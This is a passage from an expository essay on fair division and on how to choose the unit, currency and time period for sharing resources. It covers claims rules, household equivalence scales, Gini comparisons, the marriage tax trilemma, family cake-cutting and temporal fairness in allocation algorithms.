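One reason to count people's claims is that they may have earned them. If the owners of a firm set their salaries according to how much each contributes, paying everyone the same after a bad month ignores the extra work some of them did. People also make plans around promises, and someone who has already retired can't easily make up for a smaller pension. Ignoring claims may cause trouble even where they have no legal force. In a separate paper, Gächter and Riedl found that such claims shape negotiators' opening offers and concessions, and called them a "moral property right".

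However, a claim can result from luck or an earlier injustice. If an employer underpaid a woman for decades, her pension contributions were probably lower too, and a proportional cut preserves the disadvantage. Past earnings may also be a poor guide to present contributions. Moulin points out that the musicians' old salaries are a reasonable guide if their contributions to the performance are separable. If the contributions are as inseparable as two hands clapping, the salaries don't show who produced what, and the musicians might split the proceeds equally. Even then, Moulin keeps the old salaries as a floor in a good year, so that nobody loses by joining the duo. With $190,000 to divide, the violinist would get $100,000 and the pianist $90,000.

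Which rule is suitable also depends on what a claim represents. When a pharmacist runs short of insulin, Moulin favours equal losses, because a prescription reflects a need and each missing unit may do about the same harm to any patient. For sleeping pills or diet pills, where demand doesn't reflect an objective need, he prefers equal awards.

Moulin's fund-raising case can use the same numbers as the estate. Two donors pledge 300 and 100 to a project that turns out to cost only 200. If both are equally able to pay, he would charge them 100 each, so the more generous donor gets the whole rebate. Equal rebates of 100 would leave the generous donor paying 200 and the other nothing. If the pledges reflect what each can afford, he finds payments of 150 and 50 more natural. Here the person with the larger number wants equal amounts, because the amounts are costs.

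Anyone specifying a rule should also check whether people can get more by changing their claims. If the person with a claim of 100 on the estate could pass it off as 300, the proportional rule would pay them 100 instead of 50. Under equal awards, nobody gains by exaggerating. But the person with the claim of 300 could divide it among three relatives, making four claims of 100 that would each receive 50. The family would then get 150 instead of 100. Under equal losses, the same split would reduce the family's total from 200 to 150, and small claimants would do better to combine their claims. Only the proportional rule pays the family 150 whether or not the claim is split, which makes it well suited to bankruptcies, where creditors can often transfer their claims.

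## Persons, households or groups

Under the equal awards rule, a family can receive more money by splitting its claim among its members, because the rule equalizes awards between claimants rather than families. A similar choice of whom to count arises wherever people share money as households, teams or nations. People who agree to equalize dollars still have to decide whose dollars to add together before comparing.

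Suppose two teams of two people share $200 in bonuses.

| Plan | North team | South team | Gap between team totals | Widest gap between persons | Gini among persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal teams | $10 and $90 | $50 and $50 | $0 | $80 | 0.30 |
| Similar persons | $45 and $45 | $55 and $55 | $20 | $10 | 0.05 |

The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same, towards 1, when one person has everything. It equals the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people, divided by the number of people times the total they share. Under the equal-teams plan the gaps add up to $240, so the coefficient is 240 ÷ (4 × 200) = 0.30.

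If the unit is the team, the equal-teams plan is perfectly equal and the other plan isn't. If the unit is the person, the similar-persons plan is much closer to equality. The variance, another measure of spread, shows where the difference comes from, because it splits exactly into two parts:

variance among persons = variance between team averages + average variance within teams

Total inequality is 800 under the equal-teams plan (0 between teams + 800 within them) and 25 under the similar-persons plan (25 between teams + 0 within them). Equalizing team totals removes the inequality between teams but does not reduce the inequality within them.

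When teams differ in size, even "equal between teams" can mean either equal totals or equal averages per member. If a team of two and a team of eight share the $200, equal totals give $50 to each member of the small team and $12.50 to each member of the large one. Equal averages give everyone $20, but the large team then gets four times as much as the small one.

### What an equivalence scale does

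The problem is most common with households. Surveys usually record income or spending by household, but most people want to know how individuals live. Dividing the household total by the number of members doesn't show this, because people who live together share some of what they buy.

Jolliffe, Lakner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Global Inequality*, express this in a formula. Let p be the fraction of a household's spending that goes on private goods such as food, which only one person can eat. The rest goes on goods such as shelter and heat, which everyone at home can enjoy in full. Each member of a household with n people and income Y then lives as well as a single person with an income of

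Y × (p/n + 1 − p)

Dividing Y by the right equivalence scale gives the same result. The scale equals the headcount if all spending is private and 1 if all of it is shared, in which case a family of four lives as well on $1,600 as a single person would. For a household of four, using the square-root scale amounts to assuming that two thirds of spending is private.

A scale that suits one country may not suit another. Jolliffe and colleagues estimate that food takes 61 percent of spending in low-income countries and 19 percent in high-income ones. They count food as private and assume that half of all other spending is too, which makes the private fraction 81 percent in low-income countries and 60 percent in high-income ones. Under the formula, a family of four would need about 2.5 times a single person's income in a low-income country and 1.8 times in a high-income one. They admit that the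 assumption about other spending is crude.

Most statisticians use a fixed convention instead. *Inequality and welfare estimates using two alternative weighting schemes* (Bönke and Schröder, 2007) describes three common ones, two of which come from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The table uses all three to compare a family of two adults and two children that has $4,500 a month with a single adult who has $2,000.

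| Method | Divisor for the family | Family's equivalent income | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household total | 1 | $4,500 | family |
| Square root of headcount | 2 | $2,250 | family |
| Modified OECD scale: 1, plus 0.5 per further adult and 0.3 per child | 2.1 | $2,143 | family |
| Original OECD scale: 1, plus 0.7 per further adult and 0.5 per child | 2.7 | $1,667 | single adult |
| Headcount | 4 | $1,125 | single adult |

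The two OECD scales disagree about who is better off whenever the family's income is between $4,200 and $5,400. An official with instructions to help the poorer household would help the family under the original scale and the single adult under the modified one. (Some allocations hold up under a whole range of scales, which helps when nobody can agree on the right one.)

The choice also affects measured inequality across a population. According to *Inequality Measures, Equivalence Scales and Adjustment for Household Size and Composition*, it generally rises as the scale gives more weight to children and falls as the scale gives more weight to adults. The result depends on where large families and children are in the income distribution.

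### How many times a household counts

After converting incomes, a statistician still has to decide whether to count each household once, once for each member, or in proportion to its equivalence scale.

Suppose a single person has $400 a month, one family of four has $3,200, and another family of four has $12,000. Under the square-root scale, their equivalent incomes are $400, $1,600 and $6,000. If the middle family gives $800 to the single person, the single person has $1,200 and the family has $2,400, which is also an equivalent income of $1,200. The two poorer households now have the same equivalent income, and the richest household's is unchanged.

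| How each household counts | Gini before the transfer | Gini after |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.467 | 0.381 |
| Once per person (1, 4 and 4) | 0.352 | 0.356 |
| By its scale (1, 2 and 2) | 0.400 | 0.369 |

Inequality between persons rose, although a better-off household gave money to a worse-off one. The $800 raised one person's equivalent income by $800 but lowered that of four people by $400 each. The sum of everyone's equivalent income therefore fell from $30,800 to $30,000, and the rich family's share of it rose from 78 to 80 percent. This increase outweighed the effect of the smaller gap between the other two households.

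The economist Paul Glewwe discovered this effect. The subtitle of his 1991 paper, *Household equivalence scales and the measurement of inequality*, describes the same transfer in reverse, in which measured inequality can fall when poorer people give money to richer ones. Counting each household once avoids the problem in the table, but it can still occur in other cases, such as when a single person gives money to a slightly poorer family while several other households are much richer than both.

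Counting households by their scale avoids this problem. The equivalent incomes then always add up to the actual money (400 + 2 × 1,600 + 2 × 6,000 = $15,600), so a transfer can't change the total. But each member of a four-person family counts only half as much as someone who lives alone. The economist Trannoy quotes Udo Ebert, an advocate of this method, acknowledging the objection that not all persons seem to have the same weight.

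Shorrocks (2004), in *Inequality and Welfare Evaluation of Heterogeneous Income Distributions*, traces the dispute to two principles that both sound reasonable. One is that inequality should rise whenever income moves towards someone with a higher standard of living. The other is that inequality should stay the same if someone is replaced by a person with different needs but the same standard of living. Shorrocks proves that when needs differ, no measure that responds smoothly to income can satisfy both. For inequality in money, he finds it natural to keep the transfer principle, which leads to counting by scale. For inequality in living standards, which he thinks empirical studies should focus on, he prefers the replacement principle, which leads to counting persons.

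In real data the difference is usually small. Bönke and Schröder compared the two methods in 20 European countries and found that counting by scale gave a higher Gini everywhere except Poland and Russia. In the United Kingdom, under the square-root scale, the gap was only 0.0042. Still, Ireland and Spain swapped places in the ranking under all three scales. The choice of method matters little when describing a country, but it matters when using the Gini to approve or reject particular transfers. In the example above, using it this way would mean rejecting a gift that most people would call equalizing.

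### Why marriage changes the tax bill

Legislators also have to choose a unit to tax, either the person or the couple. Many people want an income tax to meet three conditions: people with higher incomes should pay a larger percentage, couples with the same joint income should pay the same tax, and marriage shouldn't change what anyone owes. *Beyond the Marriage Tax Trilemma* (Hemel, 2019) uses two couples to show how these conditions conflict. Addison and Blake earn $100,000 each, while Casey earns $200,000 and Dana earns nothing. In the table, each couple pays what its members would pay as single people, so marriage never affects the bill.

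| Tax | On $0 | On $100,000 | On $200,000 | Addison and Blake | Casey and Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% up to $100,000, 40% above | $0 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Flat 25% | $0 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Flat 35%, minus $10,000 per person | −$10,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

With the graduated rates in the top row, Casey and Dana pay $20,000 more than Addison and Blake on the same joint income. The government could charge both couples $60,000, but then Addison and Blake would pay $20,000 more for being married. If it charged both $40,000, Casey and Dana would save $20,000 by marrying. Under a flat 25 percent tax, both couples owe the same amount whether or not they marry, but the tax isn't progressive.

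Esenwein (1993), writing for the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, gives a short proof. Let T(x) be the tax on a single person with income x. If marriage changes nothing, a couple earning a and b pays T(a) + T(b). If only joint income matters, this must equal the tax on a couple where one person earns everything:

T(a) + T(b) = T(a + b) + T(0)

If people without income pay no tax, T(0) is zero. Setting b equal to a then gives T(2a) = 2T(a), so someone with twice the income pays exactly twice the tax. Under a progressive tax, they would pay more than twice as much.

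The proof depends on T(0) being zero. Hemel points out that a flat tax with a payment to every person satisfies all three conditions, which he credits to a 1986 article by Jane Fraser. In the bottom row, the tax is 35 percent of income minus $10,000 per person. Addison pays 25 percent of income and Casey pays 30 percent, but both couples owe $50,000 whether or not they are married. The tax is T(x) = tx − g, where t is the rate and g is the payment, so both sides of the equation equal t(a + b) − 2g. The average rate, t − g/x, rises with income. The three conditions are therefore incompatible only if people with no income neither pay nor receive anything, or if the rate on each extra dollar rises with income.

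US law has both graduated rates and joint taxation, so marriage affects what many couples pay. By Hemel's calculations for 2018, two single parents with one child each and a combined income of $200,000 would pay $5,643 more a year if they married, assuming they earned equal amounts. If one of them earned all of it, marrying would save them $9,719.

Hemel doubts that couples with the same joint income should pay the same tax. If one spouse earns $100,000 and the other stays at home, the one at home can look after the children. A couple earning $50,000 each probably has to pay someone else to do so, which leaves them less able to pay tax. Apps and Rees (2020), in *Inequality Measurement and Tax/Transfer Policy*, make a related objection to equivalence scales. They argue that ranking households by total income divided by a scale supports tax policies that disadvantage low- to middle-income households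 and women who are second earners. Both objections give reasons to look at how a couple earned its income before treating it as one taxpayer, though neither makes the person the right unit for every purpose.

### A share that is fair to a family

So far, a single number has represented each household's standard of living. When relatives want different things from the same property, a single number may hide the disagreement. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan (2015), in *Fair Cake-Cutting among Families*, study how to divide land or time among families whose members use the family's share together. In their example, two families with equal rights divide four plots in a row. The table shows what each plot is worth to each person.

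| | Plot 1 | Plot 2 | Plot 3 | Plot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (first family) | 60 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Bob (first family) | 50 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Chana (first family) | 10 | 80 | 3 | 3 |
| David (second family) | 3 | 3 | 60 | 30 |
| Esther (second family) | 3 | 3 | 60 | 30 |
| Frank (second family) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 90 |

Segal-Halevi and Nitzan consider three definitions of a share that is fair to a family as a whole. If everyone values everything being divided at 96, a person who considers half a fair share wants the family to get at least 48.

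- It is fair on average if the mean of the members' valuations is at least 48.
- It is unanimously fair if every member values it at 48 or more.
- It is democratically fair if at least half the members do.

Giving plots 1 and 2 to the first family and the rest to the second meets all three definitions, since everyone values their family's share at 90. But suppose the first family gets only plot 1. Alice and Bob value it at 60 and 50 and are satisfied, so the share is democratically fair. Chana values it at 10, which brings the average down to 40, so the share is not fair on average. If the second family gets only plot 4, its share is fair on average but not democratically fair. Its members value the plot at 30, 30 and 90, so the average is 50, but David and Esther both think they have been cheated.

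Each definition has a practical drawback. Averages make sense only if people's valuations share a common scale, such as dollars, and they let one enthusiastic relative outweigh two unhappy ones. Unanimity needs no common scale, but in the worst case it requires as many separate pieces of land as there are people, even with two families, and a state or farm made up of scattered plots is hard to use.

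Democratic fairness is easier to achieve with two families than with more. Someone moves a marker across the land from left to right and stops as soon as half the members of either family think the left part is worth half the total. That family takes the left part, and the other family takes the right. At least half the members of the other family still think the right part is worth half or more, so one cut is enough. With three or more families, it may be impossible to satisfy half of each family while giving every family one unbroken piece.

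The same choice arises when the aim is to avoid envy. *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting among Families* (Segal-Halevi and Nitzan, 2016) defines a family as free of envy on average, unanimously or by majority, depending on whose comparison with the other families' shares counts.

### Which unit people use

Few experiments directly test whether people care more about equality between groups or between persons, but several are relevant. In *Microjustice and macrojustice*, Brickman, Folger and colleagues (1981) argue that people use one set of criteria to judge whether an individual's reward is fair and another to judge the distribution across society. People may therefore consider every individual reward fair but the overall distribution unfair. For instance, staff at a sales firm that pays everyone the same commission rate might accept each payment but still object that three people earned most of the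 money.

The same people can therefore give different answers when surveyed about individual cases and about the whole distribution. Someone might approve of Ann's $10 and Ben's $90 after hearing what each did, but reject the equal-teams plan after seeing all four bonuses together.

In a study by Olson, Dweck and colleagues (2011), children saw that members of one group had more than members of another, and then gave out further resources to new members of the same groups. A child who looked only at the new recipients would have had no obvious reason to favour either.

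In an experiment with Black and White groups, children aged 7.5 to 11.5 gave more to whichever group had less, while those aged 3.5 to 7.5 gave more to the group that already had more. When the groups were Asian and White, or invented for the experiment, children of all ages favored the group that had more. Equal sharing was never a common response. The children therefore took group membership into account, but usually not to make the groups equal. Because older children corrected the gap only when Black people were involved, they may have been drawing on what they had learned about a particular history rather than applying a general rule about groups.

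Adults also respond to groups that have no social meaning. Williams, Zax and colleagues (2020) describe partition dependence, a tendency to distribute things differently depending on how the options are grouped. They asked adults and children to give food tokens to animals at a zoo, with 12 tokens for each adult. If three animals are shown separately, an even split gives each of them four tokens. If two of them share an enclosure, someone who divides evenly between enclosures gives six tokens to the animal on its own and three to each of the others. Similarly, in the experiment on bonuses in workplace hierarchies, dividing by rank produced more unequal pay.

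These results show that people's choice of unit can depend on how a problem is presented, just as their choice of currency can depend on the quantity they see. Which unit people would defend after considering both is still unknown. To find out, researchers could show people the two plans for the $200 bonus with the team totals, with the individual amounts, or with both, and ask them to choose a plan each time.

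### Facts that can settle the unit

Knowing what people will do with their shares can often help a specifier choose between counting persons and counting households. Suppose a single person and a family of four inherit a field and each party gets half. If the family uses its half as a shared garden, every member has the use of half the field. If the family divides its half into private plots, each member gets only an eighth of the field, while the single person has half. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan say that in the second case it makes sense to treat the person as the unit, so that each of the five gets a fifth of the field by his or her own valuation.

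It also matters who controls the money after it arrives. Jolliffe and colleagues describe a household of five in Botswana with an average of $3.15 a day each. If each member gets $2.15, the World Bank's extreme poverty line at the time, and one member also takes the rest, that person has $7.15. A statistic based on household averages would still show five people with $3.15 each. An equal grant per household would do little for the other four if the same person controlled it, so the city might do better to pay each adult separately.

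Across 165 countries, Jolliffe and colleagues calculate a global Gini of 0.62 if households share everything equally. It rises to 0.69 if each household brings its members up to a poverty line for its country, as far as it can, and gives the rest to one person. Allowing for shared goods instead lowers it to 0.56. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its scenarios are meant to show how much the assumptions could matter, not how families behave. But the range is far wider than the differences Bönke and Schröder found between ways of counting households, so finding out who gets what within households may be more useful than refining how households are counted.

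Finally, the specifier can ask who has the claim. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan note that when siblings inherit their parents' land, each is entitled to an equal part, regardless of the size of their own family. Whether grandchildren inherit as individuals or share their late parent's part is a separate choice. When several families buy a holiday apartment together, each family's share of the year naturally depends on how much it paid.

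The right unit for the same people can depend on what the money is for. If the city's $1,200 is for winter heating and the two households have similar homes, $600 for each household is reasonable, because four people can share the same warm room. If it is for school meals, the city should count the children. If it is a refund for overcharging on water bills, the money belongs to whoever paid the bills, however many people used the water.

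## One round or the whole period

A refund on water bills is a single payment, but people often divide things repeatedly, such as chores, night shifts or a yearly budget. They then have to choose the assessment period, which can be one round or the whole series.

Suppose Nora and Sam divide ten units of something in each of two rounds.

| | Round 1: Nora and Sam | Round 2: Nora and Sam | Total: Nora and Sam |
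|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Plan Q | 5.5 and 4.5 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 11 and 9 |

Over the whole period, P is perfectly equal and Q leaves Nora 2 ahead. Within each round, Q is nearly equal and P gives one person everything. (Splitting each round five and five would be equal either way, so the conflict arises only when something rules that out.)

The better plan for them depends partly on what the units are. If each unit is $100 and both can save and borrow, Sam loses little by waiting for his turn. If the units are meals, he goes hungry in round 1 and can't make up for it by eating twice as much later. He also bears the risk that round 2 never happens. If the chance of that is 20 percent, his expected total is 8 under P, slightly less than the 8.1 under Q.

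The number of rounds matters too. If Nora and Sam keep alternating under P, their running totals never differ by more than 10. Under Q, the gap grows by 1 each round, so it is 10 after ten rounds and 50 after fifty.

### Whole lives or parts of lives

Philosophers have discussed the same choice on the scale of a lifetime. Most egalitarians assumed that we should compare people's whole lives, until Dennis McKerlie questioned this in *Equality and Time* (1989). On the whole-lives view, a society can be very unequal at every moment and still be just, as long as the differences cancel out over people's lifetimes.

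In *Inequality*, an essay that summarizes his 1993 book, the philosopher Larry Temkin (2001) imagines that God has two equally deserving servants. For forty years one enjoys every blessing and the other lives in misery, and then they change places for another forty. Temkin doesn't think the second forty years remove the complaint about the first. He says the same of a caste system in which everyone eventually spends time in each caste.

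There are two main alternatives. The simultaneous-segments view compares people at the same date, for example an old woman's life today with a young man's. The corresponding-segments view compares them at the same stage of life, such as her youth with his. The table applies all three views to cases from *Equality of when?* (Galanis and Veneziani, 2017), which divides each life into four stages and records how well off the person is in each.

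| Case | Whole lives | Same date | Same stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is born together and gets 5, 5, 5, 5 | equal | equal | equal |
| Born together; half get 10, 10, 0, 0 and half get 0, 0, 10, 10 | equal | unequal | unequal |
| Born together; half get 10, 10, 10, 10 and half get 0, 0, 0, 0 | unequal | unequal | unequal |
| Born at different dates; everyone gets 1, 2, 3, 4 | equal | unequal | equal |

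The main objection to the whole-lives view is that it treats the top two rows as equally good. But the other two views have trouble with the next pair of rows. If we measure inequality by adding up the gaps between someone in one half and someone in the other, the total is 40 in both cases, 10 for each of four stages. Changing places makes no difference to that total, even though it gives everyone a turn at being well off, while without it half the people never get one.

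Comparing people only at the same date has further problems. As McKerlie notes, nobody is owed compensation for past inequality under this view, so the servant who suffered for forty years would have no claim to a better second half. Galanis and Veneziani add a case in which a nuclear plant will eventually explode. Until then, people alive at the same date are equally well off, and afterwards everyone has nothing. Someone born at date 6 gets 430 over a lifetime and someone born at date 10 gets zero, yet there is no inequality under this view.

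The usual objection to comparing corresponding stages is that it permits a society where the young are always happy and the old always live in despair. Galanis and Veneziani reply that the old were once young too, so nobody has received less than anyone else. They suspect that people who object really want everyone to have enough at every age. They think a society should aim for equality at corresponding stages, though they accept that no single view captures every judgment about existing inequalities. Temkin also thinks each view is plausible in some cases and implausible in others. Transfers from the young to the old are a difficult case because many old people are worse off than the young are today, but it is much less clear that they have had worse lives.

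*Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2003) proposes a fourth comparison, which matches the best part of one life with the best part of another, the second best with the second best, and so on. Plan P is equal by this comparison, since Nora and Sam each have a best round of 10 and a worst round of 0. It would be unequal if Nora got 5 twice while Sam got 10 and 0, although their totals would be the same.

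Part of what is wrong with rotating castes may be how people treat each other while one caste is on top. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure discusses this kind of concern in *Justice Across Ages* and later work. According to *Relational and Distributive Equality* (2023), she separates equal relations from equal distribution partly by whether we judge a moment or a stretch of time. The paper argues that the line is less clear than that, because some concerns about distribution apply to a moment and some about relations apply to longer periods.

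Nora and Sam start together, so comparing them at the same date or at the same stage favours plan Q, while comparing their totals favours plan P. But intuitions about forty years of misery may not apply to who gets the better parking space this week. The case against plan P is stronger when a round is long and going without does serious harm.

### Equality between groups and between years

Eek and Selart (2009), in *The choice between allocation principles*, tested whether people care as much about equality over time as about equality between groups. They asked 190 students and employees in Sweden to imagine that a company was investing in staff training. For half the participants, the money went to two work groups, and for the rest it went to one group over two years. In one of the twelve tasks, the options were 2,925 and 2,925 Swedish kronor per employee (equal amounts), 3,190 and 3,450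 (the largest total), or 3,500 and 3,000 (the most for one group or year).

The equal option was always worse for both groups or both years. In each task, participants picked the fairest option and the best one. The table shows the average number of times, out of twelve, that they chose each option. The ranges cover participants whose own group received money and those who judged other groups.

| Question | Money divided between | Equal amounts | Largest total | Most for one |
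|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is fairest? | two groups | 9.9–10.6 | 0.3–0.9 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Which is fairest? | two years | 4.6–5.0 | 5.2–5.6 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Which is best? | two groups | 4.5–6.2 | 2.8–3.9 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Which is best? | two years | 2.1–2.4 | 7.0–7.3 | 0.9–2.1 |

Participants usually thought it fair to give up money so that two groups would get the same, but they were much less willing to give up money so that one group would get the same in both years. This suggests that many people don't value evenness over time for its own sake.

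It doesn't show whether they would prefer P or Q. In the version with two years, all the money went to the same group, so nobody was behind anyone else. Under plan P, Sam sees Nora get everything in round 1. Earlier experiments give some reason to expect people to focus on the current round. Exley and Kessler's planners often equalized the tokens they were handling and ignored the totals, and many people split lottery tickets evenly again after a draw. Someone who sees only round 2 of plan P might therefore divide it five and five, which would leave Nora with 15 and Sam with 5. Researchers could test this by showing some participants one round at a time and others both rounds together.

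### Why taking turns needs a memory

A computer program that divides things repeatedly needs an exact rule about when to compare shares. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the choice with 80,000 vaccine doses for two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B for the next two. The other sends 10,000 a month to each for four months. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses, but under the first plan B has none after two months, when the disease may already be spreading. COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines, wanted participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its algorithm took past deliveries into account.

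Alamdari and colleagues distinguish several times at which a rule can require fairness.

- Long-term fairness looks only at the end.
- Anytime fairness looks after every decision.
- Periodic fairness looks at regular intervals, such as once a month.
- Bounded fairness looks whenever some condition holds, for instance after each million doses.

Suppose the rule is based on the gap between Nora's and Sam's running totals. After two rounds, the gap is 0 under P and 2 under Q, so P does better on long-term fairness. If the gaps after every round are added up, P scores 10 and Q scores 3 (1 after round 1 and 2 after round 2), so Q does better on anytime fairness. If both plans continue, P becomes better on anytime fairness too in the tenth round, because the gap under Q keeps growing.

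All these checks use running totals from the start. A designer who wants only the last month to count must measure each person's position over that month. Comparing shares within each round, as the simultaneous-segments view does, would always favour Q.

Alternating can also favor whoever goes first. Alamdari and colleagues measure unfairness to a person by subtracting the average total from that person's total after each decision and adding up the results. If Nora and Sam alternate for four rounds, starting with Nora, she is 5 above average after rounds 1 and 3 and level with Sam after rounds 2 and 4, so her score is +10 and Sam's is −10. If they go in the order Nora, Sam, Sam, Nora, she is 5 above average after round 1 and 5 below after round 3, so both scores are zero.

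A rule that uses only present information can't do any of this. Imagine a machine that gives one doughnut each morning to either Nora or Sam. Both are there and hungry every morning, so a fixed rule always picks the same person. Tossing a coin would equalize their chances, but after ten mornings they would have five doughnuts each only about 25 percent of the time. If the machine records who got the last doughnut, it can alternate. If Sam sometimes stays away, it has to count how many doughnuts each person has received.

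Computer scientists call such a problem non-Markovian, meaning the right decision depends on the history as well as the present state. Alamdari and colleagues solve it by adding a memory to the state. They prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when a machine with a fixed number of internal states could compute everyone's current position. Totals that can grow without limit don't meet this condition, though a process that ends after a few hundred rounds needs only a finite memory.

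The researchers tested learning programs in a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut at a time. Five customers come and go, and a doughnut for someone who isn't there goes to waste. The researchers' own program counted how many doughnuts each customer had received. After each real decision, it also worked out what would have happened if the counts had been different, so it could learn about many histories from one experience. It scored higher than the other trained programs on a measure that rewards both more doughnuts and more even shares.

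### How quickly to forget

Between counting only this round and counting everything, a program can let old shares fade. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, did this with simulated agents that collect apples. Each agent j has a smoothed reward e, which the program updates at every step t:

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here r is the agent's new reward, γ is the rate at which agents discount future rewards, and λ is a setting the designer chooses. γλ is the fraction of the old smoothed reward that carries over at each step. Without smoothing, an agent that ate an apple a moment ago would count as having nothing.

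The agents then learn from a reward that includes a penalty for inequality:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all agents other than i. The weight α sets an agent's penalty for being behind the others, and β sets its penalty for being ahead. These penalties improved cooperation in two games, but delaying them removed the benefit. Hughes and colleagues didn't report what happens when the decay rate changes, though the formula shows how that rate affects Nora and Sam after round 2.

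| Fraction kept each round | Plan P: Nora and Sam | Gap | Plan Q: Nora and Sam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 10 | 10 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 and 10 | 5 | 8.25 and 6.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 and 10 | 1 | 10.45 and 8.55 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 10 and 10 | 0 | 11 and 9 | 2 |

If k is the fraction kept, the gap is 10(1 − k) under P and 1 + k under Q. The two gaps are equal when k is 9/11, or about 0.82. Q has the smaller gap when k is below this value, and P does when k is above it, so which plan a program counts as more equal can depend on a technical setting.

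*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) uses the same kind of fading memory directly as a standard of fairness. It suggests choosing the decay rate by its half-life, the number of rounds it takes a past share to lose half its weight. The half-life is about 7 rounds if the program keeps 0.9 of the old total each round, and about 69 if it keeps 0.99. At 0.99, that is about ten weeks if a round lasts a day, but just over an hour if a round lasts a minute.

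The rate matters most when people join at different times. Suppose Nora is alone for ten rounds and gets one unit in each, and then Sam arrives. A program that counts all past units in full and always helps whoever has less would give Sam the next ten units. If it keeps 0.9 of each person's past total each round, Sam gets five units before Nora gets another, and if it keeps 0.5, he gets one. Kumar and Yeoh think that counting the past in full could be unfair to Nora, since she took nothing from Sam while he was away. Someone who compares corresponding stages might disagree, because Nora received everything in her first ten rounds and Sam would want the same in his.

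They also give a practical reason for letting the total fade. A running total can grow without limit, whereas a fading total can't exceed the largest possible share divided by 1 − k. In their simulations, a program repeatedly gave two items to members of a group of ten, two of whom usually got more out of an item than the rest. With a full memory, the program learned to divide the items fairly over periods of up to 500 rounds, but over 10,000 rounds it did no better than a program with no memory. Programs with fading memories kept inequality low even over the longest period.

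This is evidence about only one learning method. A hand-written rule that gives each item to whoever has the lowest total could easily use exact records over 10,000 rounds. Kumar and Yeoh also cite research finding that people discount distant events and forgive old offences. Forgiving an offence differs from forgetting who got the last promotion, so the research supports letting past shares fade only indirectly.

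### What an allocator can promise after every round

Temporal fair division is the study of how fair an allocation can be at every point in time when indivisible goods arrive in sequence and each is allocated permanently. No method can guarantee freedom from envy, even after the first good. If Nora and Sam both value it, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other.

A weaker standard allows envy that would disappear if one good were removed from the envied person's share. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling* (2026) requires the shares accumulated so far to meet this standard after every round. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2026) allows the removal of a chosen number of items instead of one. It also covers chores, which may be removed from the envious person's share.

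When everyone values the goods alike, giving each new good to whoever has the least so far meets the one-good standard at every point. When Nora gets a good, Sam has at least as much as she had before it. His share never shrinks, so until she gets another good, removing her latest one would remove any envy he has. Plan P meets this standard if each round's ten units count as a single good. The argument fails if people value the goods differently, because they may disagree about who has the least.

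A stricter standard requires the envy to disappear whichever good we remove, even the least valuable. No rule can guarantee this after every round, even for two people who agree on what each good is worth and know in advance which goods will arrive. Suppose goods worth 1, 1 and 10 arrive one at a time. Nora and Sam must each get one small good, since otherwise one would have both and the other nothing. Whoever then gets the large good has 11, and removing the small good still leaves 10 against the other person's 1.

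*Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Structured Constraints* (2026) also defines an approximate version, in which a person's share only has to be worth some fraction of what the other person has left after the removal. In this example the fraction can't be higher than one tenth, and it would be one thousandth if the last good were worth 1,000. A useful guarantee therefore requires limits on which goods can arrive, or permission for the allocator to delay giving them out. If the allocator gives Sam the first small good and holds the second back for one round, Sam can have both small goods and Nora the large one, which meets the stricter standard after every round.

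## How designers fix the currency and unit in a working rule

Fairness guarantees for goods that arrive one at a time require a list of people and a number for how much each person values each good. Someone has to supply both before a program can run. A designer who starts with "share the subsidy fairly" has about five decisions to make.

1. List the recipients. A housing office could list applicants, addresses or families, and this fixes the unit of distribution.
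2. Choose which facts about them the rule may use, such as income or age. In practice, these are usually facts that someone has already put on file.
3. Choose a measure of benefit, such as dollars, pounds of food or a score. This fixes the currency.
4. Choose a measure of inequality, so that the program can rank allocations that fall short of perfect equality. This step also settles whether it compares awards or final holdings.
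5. Set the assessment period.

### A subsidy in formal notation

Mendez and Kampik's definition of equality comes from their metamodel, a template for writing such decisions down. It lists agents, resources and the attributes of each, such as how much an agent needs or how much a resource is worth. An outcome is a set of pairs that records who receives what. A fairness measure takes an outcome and returns a number from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair).

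In one of Mendez and Kampik's examples, six people apply for a subsidy that comes in awards worth 10, 20 or 30. Alice and David need 10, Bob and Eve need 20, and Carol and Frank need 30. Mendez and Kampik stipulate that an outcome is fair if everyone gets one of the two larger awards, and they judge the outcomes in the top two rows of the table. The other rows and the last three columns apply definitions from elsewhere in their paper. Equality means that everyone's awards are worth the same, equity means that everyone gets at least what they need, and strict equity means that everyone gets exactly what they need.

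| Awards to Alice, Bob, Carol, David, Eve, Frank | Total | A larger award for all | Equality | Equity | Strict equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 180 | fair | fair | fair | unfair |
| 30, 20, 10, 30, 20, 10 | 120 | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 120 | fair | fair | unfair | unfair |
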